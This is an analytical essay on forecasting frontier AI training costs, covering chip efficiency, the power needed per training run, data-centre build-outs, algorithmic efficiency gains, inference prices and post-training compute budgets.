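The white paper gives two growth rates for chip efficiency. Operations per joule grew 40% a year among nine widely used AI chips (interval 30% to 60%) and 26% a year among 47 GPUs used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023 (interval 23% to 29%). EPRI considers the lower rate more statistically robust but possibly less representative of the leading chips.

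Data on Nvidia's leading chips fit the lower rate better, at least in 16-bit format. The H100 performs 3.4 times as many operations per joule as the V100, which came out about five years earlier, so efficiency grew roughly 28% a year. The Blackwell B200 improved on the H100 by about 60% over two years, or 27% a year. Data on Google's TPUs fit a higher rate, since the TPU v6 was 67% more efficient than the v5e, released just over a year before.

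Switching to less precise number formats also saves energy. According to Epoch AI, over ten years better hardware reduced the power needed for a given amount of training compute 12-fold, lower precision reduced it 8-fold and longer runs reduced it 4-fold. As with cost, the savings from lower precision are one-off.

Chips won't reach the physical limits of energy efficiency soon. EPRI cites an estimate that current types of processor could become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient as they are now. Even a 50-fold improvement would take 15 years at 30% a year.

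### Power per training run

With utilisation and overhead held constant, the growth rates obey

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × duration growth)

In EPRI's example, training compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and training duration 1.26-fold. Energy use therefore grows 2.9-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.4) and power about 2.3-fold (2.9 ÷ 1.26). By the same method, a hundredfold increase in compute over three years requires 36 times the energy and 18 times the power, or 50 and 25 times if chip efficiency improves by only 26% a year.

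Direct estimates of power are close to EPRI's 2.3. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 45 models released since 2010 that ranked in the top ten by training compute at the time. Their power grew by a factor of 2.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.9 to 2.2. A similar fit to 29 top-five models gave 2.2, and one to 175 notable models gave 1.8. Epoch AI infers each run's peak power from its hardware, not from metered electricity.

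The two methods agree partly because EPRI used the duration trend for notable models generally, whose training runs grew 26% longer each year. Runs for frontier models have grown about 50% longer each year since 2018, and with that rate the formula gives 1.9 instead of 2.3.

The 2025 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, also gives a doubling every year, though it relies on Epoch AI for much of its data on models. Using data on more than 500 AI supercomputers rather than on models, Epoch AI found that the power requirements of the leading supercomputers had doubled every year.

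The annual rate hides large differences between generations. In Epoch AI's table, peak power grew by a factor of 1.6 a year from GPT-3 (4.8 MW) to GPT-4 (19 MW), then by a factor of 2.5 a year from GPT-4 to Grok-3 (110 MW). EPRI puts the cluster that trained Grok-3 at around 150 MW, more than a third above Epoch AI's figure.

Companies can't limit power demand indefinitely by training for longer. The longest disclosed run among recent large models, for Falcon-180B, took 180 days, about twice as long as GPT-4's. If duration grew 26% a year from 100 days, it would pass 400 days (about 13 months) in six years. EPRI cites an estimate that once a run exceeds 14 or 15 months, a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Competition probably makes companies stop much sooner.

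EPRI therefore expects training runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year up to 2030. It combines this with compute growth of 3.6 to 4.9 times a year and efficiency gains of 33–52%. The top of the efficiency range includes a switch to 8-bit training. Sampling from these ranges gives power growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, with a median of 2.6. The largest run would then draw 1–2 gigawatts (GW) by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

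EPRI acknowledges that the factors may not be independent, which is the weak point. If training runs stop getting longer, companies could build larger clusters to keep compute growing at the same rate, or they could let compute grow more slowly. Only the larger clusters would push power growth above its historical rate.

### Forecasts against what companies built

GPT-6 Astra is an early test of the forecast. EPRI's fitted trend starts at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, and its growth rates imply roughly 300–470 MW by September 2026, when Astra was released. Blackwell GPUs are rated at about 1,000 to 1,200 watts each, so 100,000 of them would draw 240–290 MW at peak with the overheads Epoch AI used for Grok 4. OpenAI used more than 100,000, so Astra's peak power draw was probably near the bottom of the forecast range.

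Data centres have grown faster than training runs. In September 2024, Colossus 1, xAI's first site in Memphis, had 100,000 GPUs and a capacity of about 150 MW. Doubling every year would have brought the largest site to 600 MW two years later. By then the largest was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power, which covers computing hardware alone. Adding Epoch AI's default 40% for cooling and other equipment gives about 1.3 GW, more than twice the forecast.

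By November, the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had overtaken Colossus 2 in power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW of IT power and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, third at 824 MW. Epoch AI expects about 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity, so its chips must do more computation per watt than New Carlisle's.

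A training run may use only part of a large site. Astra's GPUs and servers would have needed 200–240 MW of IT power, less than a third of what Abilene had by November. The rest of a site can serve customers, run experiments or train other models. Using the largest data centre as a stand-in for the largest run will therefore overestimate the run's power.

Plans for individual sites have held up fairly well so far:

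| Site | Earlier plan or forecast | Estimate in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.2 GW in 2026 | 824 MW of IT power, or 1.0–1.2 GW with cooling |
| Colossus 2 | 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Meta Hyperion | 1.5 GW by the end of 2027 | 1.6 GW of IT power expected in 2028 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 1.5 GW in 2027, possibly delayed or cancelled | 2.3 GW of IT power expected in 2028 |

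The Colossus 2 forecast comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and the other plans come from EPRI's list. Epoch AI has been too pessimistic about Hyperion. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave an expected date of late 2029 or 2030.

Sites already under construction are easier to forecast than announced ones. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 announced projects of over 100 MW since early 2021, while Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that by 2027 frontier runs would need 5 GW spread over several sites. That is more than twice the IT power of the largest single site on Epoch AI's list for 2028.

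Estimates of the industry's total power have changed more. EPRI assumed about 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025 and growth of 60–70% a year, which would bring the total above 100 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the total at roughly 30 GW by the last quarter of 2025. Different ways of counting chips and overhead may explain part of the gap. Still, a growth rate is of little use to a grid planner if the starting point could be off by a factor of two or three.

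### Why power grows in steps

According to Epoch AI, gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build, measured from the start of land clearing until the whole facility, including cooling, reaches 1 GW. Epoch AI gets the dates by analysing permits, company statements and satellite images. When the images show a finished roof, it usually assumes another 150 days for fitting out the building and installing the chips.

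Smaller sites can open much faster. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. xAI did this partly by installing gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Quartz (2026) reported a 12-month target for Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt.

Companies add capacity one building or phase at a time, so it jumps when a phase opens and stays flat in between. In Epoch AI's data, the computing capacity of the largest site rose only 4% between late December 2025 and late February 2026, from 470,000 to 490,000 H100 equivalents. It then rose 41% in less than four weeks, when New Carlisle expanded to 690,000.

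The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. These rates equal 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so computing capacity per watt at the largest site has grown by about 43% a year. This is close to the higher estimate of chip efficiency growth, though part of the growth may reflect which company's chips the largest site used.

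Because data centers take a long time to build, a projected trend can also be checked against sites already planned. If IT power kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, the largest site would have about 3.6 GW by spring 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2.3 GW. To reach 3.6 GW by then, a company would have to start soon and build unusually fast.

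Developers can also link several sites to get around the limits of a single one. Google has trained Gemini models across data centres in different metropolitan areas. Linked sites need fast connections and can lose efficiency to delays in exchanging data, but they may become necessary. Ostrovsky notes that training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 GW.

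### Electricity's share of the cost

The 9% share of amortised cost that Cottier and colleagues attribute to energy covers only the final run. For the whole development budget, including staff, the share was 2–6% in the four models they studied. They calculate the cost of energy as

energy cost = chip-hours × rated power × average share of rated power × cooling overhead × electricity price

At Epoch AI's assumed range of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 would have cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5–13% of the estimated $490 million total. If energy is 9% of a training run's amortised cost, doubling the electricity price raises that cost by only 9%.

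Energy's share could rise slowly, because computing power per dollar has recently grown 49% a year, faster than computing power per watt. If electricity prices stay constant and these rates continue, the share would rise from 9% to about 12% in five years if computing power per watt grows 40% a year, or to 19% if it grows 26%.

Even then, chips and other hardware would cost far more than electricity, so companies that can afford the chips can usually afford to power them. Getting a grid connection quickly is harder, which is why some developers pay for their own gas turbines. Electricity therefore matters to a cost forecast mainly because a late connection can delay a training run.

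## Algorithmic efficiency gains

The forecasts so far treat every FLOP as equally useful, but developers keep improving model designs, training methods and data so that the same performance takes fewer FLOPs. A forecaster who ignores these gains will overestimate the cost of reproducing an old model, and one who misapplies them can be off by a factor of ten on the cost of the next model.

### How researchers measure efficiency

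The usual method is to fix a level of performance, such as a benchmark score, and find the least training compute that reached it at each date. A trend fitted to these points gives a halving time h, the number of months in which the compute requirement falls by half. After t months,

compute needed = original compute × (1/2)^(t/h)

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years. At that rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train, with about 2.6×10^24 FLOP two years later. An eight-month halving time is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times a year.

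*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, describes the weaknesses of this work. Each data point needs a training compute figure, which developers often keep secret, and a benchmark that stays informative for years, which few do. A trend line through the record-holders at one performance level may rest on a handful of models, and Ho notes that such lines have occasionally given rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Researchers can instead fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, which uses more data, but the result depends on how they assume compute, performance and time are related.

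### What the studies found

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published the first well-known estimate in 2020. They counted the operations that later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives their result as a 44-fold drop in required operations over the seven years to 2019, or 1.7-fold a year.

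Ho and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction, from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which the value of each parameter and each token of training data grows exponentially over time. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, that interval allows for anything from a 3.3-fold to a 28-fold reduction in the compute needed.

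The true uncertainty is probably wider still, because the fit assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Ho now calls this assumption "clearly false". Parker Whitfill argued that companies with better methods also tend to use more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho accepts that the real growth rate might be up to nine times slower than his paper estimated.

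More recent estimates are mostly higher, but they measure different things.

| Source | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.8–5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, rebuilt from experiments | 2.1 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) | Training compute for equal performance | 2–6 |
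| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | 10 (2–50) |
| Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Catching up with a recent frontier model | 16–60 |

Scher doesn't fully trust the method behind the last row, and put his overall estimate at 20. Ho's figure is also a judgement, which he says could change from one day to the next. As a simpler check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores to estimate an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

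An efficiency gain of about 3 times a year is a reasonable working figure for pre-training, and the calculations below use it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, notes that three sources give similar halving times: 8 months from Ho and colleagues, 6 from a guess by Dario Amodei, and 7½ from a study of prices. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei had presumably seen the published estimates and the price study concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

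### Gains that depend on scale

All of these rates are based on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small language models with older and newer methods.

The study first reverted the improvements in a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch to the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

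They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. At a low level of performance the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, and at a higher level it needed 1/29. In other words, the Transformer's advantage grew as the models got larger. Extending the curves to 2023 compute levels, about 10^22 FLOP for the notable models they tracked, gave this breakdown:

| Source of the gain | Compute saving at 2023 levels |
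| --- | --- |
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The second row refers to DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should increase parameters and training data in equal proportion, whereas earlier advice had favoured larger models. This finding also matters more at larger scales. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain was perhaps 20-fold.

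Ho and colleagues had estimated the total gain at 22,000-fold, so Gundlach and colleagues leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data could account for some of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the effects of model recipes and data by pairing recipes from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. The oldest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on far more of the internet, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick out useful text. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation, most progress in that period came from the data.

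If gains depend on scale, compute growth and efficiency growth are not independent factors. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use increasing compute but the same algorithms. Their efficiency appears to improve 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The comparison with ordinary Transformers is the relevant one for predicting the next frontier model's cost, since nobody would train that model as an LSTM. Scale dependence also means that measured efficiency gains would slow if companies stopped scaling up.

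The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho objects to extrapolating the results about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute tested. The experiments also did not cover post-training or differences in data.

A statistical test on much larger models found no clear sign that the benefit of scale is changing. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimated how strongly training compute raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in successive periods from late 2022. The effect was somewhat larger in later periods, but the difference was never statistically significant. This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because the switch to Transformers was over by then. The test also couldn't have detected a modest change. The baseline effect was 0.64 with a standard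 error of 0.25, so a shift of 20% would be too small to detect.

### Matching an old model and building the next one

An efficiency gain reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing result, but it doesn't indicate how much a company will spend on achieving a new one.

The cost of matching an older model can fall while the cost of training a frontier model rises, as the GPT series shows. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra were released 42 months apart. With an eight-month halving time, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen 37-fold over that period, to about 5.7×10^23 FLOP, while OpenAI's estimated training compute rose 37-fold. Computing power per dollar also rose about fourfold, at 49% a year. Together, these gains would have cut the amortised cost of matching GPT-4 from $40 million to around $270,000, or to between $30,000 and $1.3 million across the 5-to-14-month interval for the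 halving time. Astra's estimated amortised cost was $480–880 million.

Developers who follow can also train on the output of a stronger model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the abilities of its "teacher", BERT, for 3% of the training compute. BERT had to be trained first, so this kind of saving is available to a company catching up, as DeepSeek was when it reported its low training cost for DeepSeek-V3, but not to whoever trains the most capable model in the world.

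*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability from the rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute. It estimates the latter by comparing models whose training compute is within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference level. A company at the frontier benefits mainly from the rise in capability. Better methods make each FLOP more valuable to it, which can be a reason to buy more compute.

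Companies sometimes use efficiency gains to train a model with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet did better on several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI then went back to a larger run for Astra. Total spending never fell, and Epoch AI's figures show compute spending growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI in years when efficiency was improving quickly.

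### Counting efficiency twice

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and efficiency improves by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 15. This measure is useful for forecasting what a model can do but not what it will cost to train, because developers pay only for the compute they use, not for the gain from better methods.

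Suppose a forecaster starts from Grok 4's estimated amortised cost of $500 million and wants to predict the cost of the largest run two years later, while computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 each year.

| Method | Compute growth over two years | Cost growth | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the trend in training compute | 25 | 11 | $5.6 billion |
| Treat effective compute as training compute | 225 | 101 | $51 billion |
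| Divide the training compute trend by efficiency | 2.8 | 1.25 | $630 million |

The second row treats the efficiency gain as extra chips that the developer must buy, which makes its cost estimate nine times too high after two years. The third row's estimate is too low by the same factor because it deducts the efficiency gain twice. The fivefold growth trend describes the compute developers actually used, which already reflects better methods, but the third row subtracts another two-thirds for those methods.

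Even if each GPT number is taken to mean 100 times the effective compute, no constant rate of efficiency improvement makes the hundredfold rule fit both the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the period from GPT-4 to Astra. The later period would require a 10,000-fold increase. Training compute supplied about 37-fold, so efficiency would have to supply the remaining 270-fold, or 5 times a year, which is well within the range of published estimates. But if efficiency had also improved fivefold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, effective compute would have grown about 6,000-fold in that step. Even at 2.8 times a year, it would have grown 1,200-fold. A forecaster could make the rule fit both periods by choosing a separate rate for each afterwards, but that freedom would let the rule fit almost any outcome.

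### The price of using a model

Another multiplier describes the cost of using models rather than training them. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 this cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how long ago models first reached a given score. Roodman and Bye (2026), summarizing the study in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that costs fall by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for games and 16 to 19 for mathematics. When models first reach a level of performance, its cost falls at a rate of 75 times a year, which slows to 4.7 times a year two years later. In their most striking example, which comes from the early period of rapid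 decline, the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question at 75% accuracy fell from about $0.30 with an OpenAI model from January 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. So the 13 reflects better algorithms, cheaper chips and lower profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study by Gundlach and colleagues, tried to separate these effects. It looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers compete on price and have little room for a margin. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it attributed the remaining price decline, about 3 times a year, to algorithms.

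Multiplying the 3-times-a-year efficiency trend by chip improvements of 1.49 times a year gives 4.5 times a year, which leaves a factor of 2.9 in Roodman's rate of 13 to explain. Lower margins, the choice of benchmarks, and Roodman's tracking of the cheapest model at each moment may each explain part of it. The estimates also cover different periods, so the 2.9 is only a rough measure of how much of Roodman's rate comes from something other than chips and the efficiency trend.

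Even the algorithmic part of a fall in the price of using a model is weak evidence about training costs, because a developer can lower that price by spending more on training. For example, if it halves the number of parameters and trains on three times as many tokens to compensate, each answer needs half the computation, but training needs 1.5 times as much.

Other ways of measuring prices give very different answers. Epoch AI's earlier *LLM inference price trends* found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers with benchmark scores and found that quality-adjusted prices only halved each year. Roodman measures the price of the cheapest adequate model, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that are poor value for money. Zhu's estimate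 is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models but moved the index by two-thirds of its measured decline.

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. The price per token kept falling, but reasoning models used enough extra tokens per task to cancel the saving.

### Whether the rate is constant

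An eight-month halving time predicts future gains only if the coming years resemble those used in the fit, and there are signs of a change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is less conclusive. Three of its four measures sped up, the fourth showed no acceleration, and several different curves fitted the data well enough that Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise rate.

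The most detailed look inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

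The main evidence, detailed in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

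*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If so, efficiency gains must have sped up by more than the overall rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes this point using effective compute. If effective compute's growth rate doubles while training compute keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

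The effect on an annual multiplier is large. Suppose that training compute grows by a factor of 5 every year, that efficiency used to improve by a factor of 3 a year, and that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which therefore used to grow by a factor of 15 (5 × 3) a year. If the index speeds up by a factor of a, effective compute grows by a factor of 15^a a year, and efficiency has to improve by a factor of 15^a ÷ 5.

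| Index growth compared with the earlier rate | Source of the figure | Implied efficiency gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 4 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 9 |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 34 |
| 2.9 | Highest alternative analysis | 515 |

The last figure is hard to believe, and the assumptions behind the table are crude. But the spread is a reason for caution about raising the efficiency multiplier because of METR's findings, since modestly different ways of analysing benchmark scores produce a hundredfold difference in the estimated efficiency gain for next year.

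Outsiders can't narrow this range much because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR also measured progress mostly on tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how much of the acceleration carries over to messier work.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the true share is below half. Researchers need computation to test their ideas, so when AI makes them more productive, a company has good reason to buy more R&D compute for them. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

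(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling R&D compute alone speeds up progress by 37%, and doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress. Tadepalli's argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because the extra compute goes into experiments rather than final runs.

This dispute matters more for a cost forecast than the exact rate does. If R&D compute produces much of the efficiency gain, the company pays for the saving on its final training run elsewhere in its development budget. A forecaster who looks only at final runs would count the saving but omit that R&D spending.

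## Post-training and inference-time computing

Before late 2024, a forecaster could estimate the cost of a final training run from pre-training alone. According to Epoch AI, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Budgets for post-training and inference-time computing began to grow after OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024.

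### What reasoning models added

One is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems and programming exercises. The developer repeats the same loop many times:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with a long chain of reasoning before the answer.
2. A program checks each answer against a known solution, or runs the code to see if it works.
3. Training adjusts the parameters so that the reasoning behind correct answers becomes more likely.

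Writing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about 6 more. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, has 37 billion active parameters and wrote roughly 2 trillion tokens in this stage:

8 × (3.7×10^10) × (2×10^12) ≈ 5.9×10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took 6×10^23 FLOP, about 20% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, and cost around $1 million.

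Reinforcement learning can account for a larger share of a run's dollar cost than of its FLOP, because it has lower utilisation than pre-training. The midpoints of the utilisation ranges that Epoch AI assumes are 12.5% for reinforcement learning and 25% for pre-training, which would make each FLOP twice as expensive in reinforcement learning. A run that splits its FLOP evenly between the two stages would then spend two-thirds of its chip budget on reinforcement learning.

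The other growing cost is inference-time compute, since a reasoning model writes out its reasoning every time someone uses it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model that Anthropic probably built it from. Reinforcement learning raised the score a little at the same answer length, but most of the improvement came from chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. Ord puts the total training cost of such early reasoning models at something like 1.01 times that of the base model, but reaching their headline performance required about 30 times as much inference compute on every question.

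### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of this shift changing a training budget. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that the new techniques had made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, at about a hundredth of the cost. It also argued that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and still get the same performance.

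Some of the evidence for large savings comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which compares o1 with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. o1 did far better on science and maths questions without using much more training compute. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it varies with the benchmark.

It illustrates the saving with two budgets for equal performance:

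| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with the older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Same performance with reasoning techniques | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

None of these dollar figures is an estimate of what OpenAI paid. The $200 million is about half the $390 million midpoint for GPT-4.5's rental price, and Epoch AI says in a footnote that GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million. The second row doesn't describe GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI scaled up GPT-5's post-training as far as it could, so that stage presumably cost well over $2 million.

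A tenfold saving made a cheaper GPT-5 possible, but OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get a better model. According to Epoch AI, it didn't because it lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Reinforcement learning is slower on a larger model because each attempt takes more compute to generate, and researchers need many trial runs before they trust a new recipe. They also need a large supply of suitable problems, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and OpenAI would have lost customers if it had delayed for long.

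A smaller model is also cheaper to serve. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model first and then a small one to imitate it.

If this account is right, the drop in compute was temporary. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse it once OpenAI had more chips and had learned to apply the new methods at scale. The hardware estimate for Astra is consistent with that expectation.

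### How long post-training can outgrow the rest

OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI is almost certain that this figure covers only reasoning training. On OpenAI's chart, an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scores about 25% on AIME, a difficult maths competition. A model with that little compute in total could hardly have done any maths.

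Suppose a run starts with 99 units of pre-training and 1 unit of reinforcement learning, and only the reinforcement learning grows, by a factor of ten every four months:

| Months | Reinforcement learning | Total | Growth of the total in four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | – |
| 4 | 10 | 109 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 100 | 199 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 10,000 | 10,099 | 9.2 |

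In the first eight months, reinforcement learning compute grows a hundredfold while total training compute only doubles. Another hundredfold increase multiplies the total by 51. If the company's training compute can grow only fivefold a year, reinforcement learning alone exceeds that limit in the eleventh month. After that, either reinforcement learning compute has to slow to the growth rate of the total, or the company has to acquire chips much faster than before.

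The starting share makes less difference than one might expect, because at this pace the two stages reach parity after

4 × log10(pre-training compute ÷ reinforcement-learning compute) months

Epoch AI's estimates for three reasoning models cover a very wide range of shares:

| Model | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Relative to pre-training | Months to parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | 4×10^19 | Under 0.01% | Over 16 |
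| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10^23 | 0.25% | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6×10^23 | 20% | 3 |

A chart at xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had used as much compute as pre-training. In November 2025, Ord didn't think OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached this point.

The coding company Cursor may have used more compute to post-train a much smaller model, Composer 1.5, than was used to pre-train its base model, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied. The agency reports that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold from Composer 1, which has the same base model. If post-training and pre-training had used equal compute in Composer 1.5, that increase would have multiplied total training compute by only 1.9. Another twentyfold increase would multiply the total by 10.5.

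Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on what share of training compute should go to reinforcement learning in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained small language models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They varied the compute for each stage and fitted a formula to the results. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Using compute for reinforcement learning too early brought little improvement, because it worked badly on weakly pre-trained models.

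These budgets went up to 10^21 FLOP, about a millionth of the estimate for Astra. A test on maths problems with a billion-parameter model also found that longer pre-training made reinforcement learning more effective, but it didn't investigate the best split. The *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that returns to reinforcement learning depend on total compute and on how the base model and the set of problems interact. The best share for chess may therefore not be the best for coding.

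For a cost forecast, the exact share of compute spent on post-training matters less than whether that share is still rising. A run that spends 28% of its compute on reinforcement learning uses 1.4 times as much as pre-training alone, and a run that spends equal amounts on post-training and pre-training uses twice as much. Either is a one-off increase, like a change of number format, and is small compared with a hundredfold multiplier. A forecaster who saw post-training compute grow tenfold in four months and applied that rate to the whole run would greatly overestimate its cost.

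### Whether more reinforcement learning is worth the money

Ord argues that reinforcement learning was good value only while it was a tiny part of the budget. His main evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's launch of o1. The model's score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference-time compute, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute. The second gain is about half the first, so rising from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the compute.

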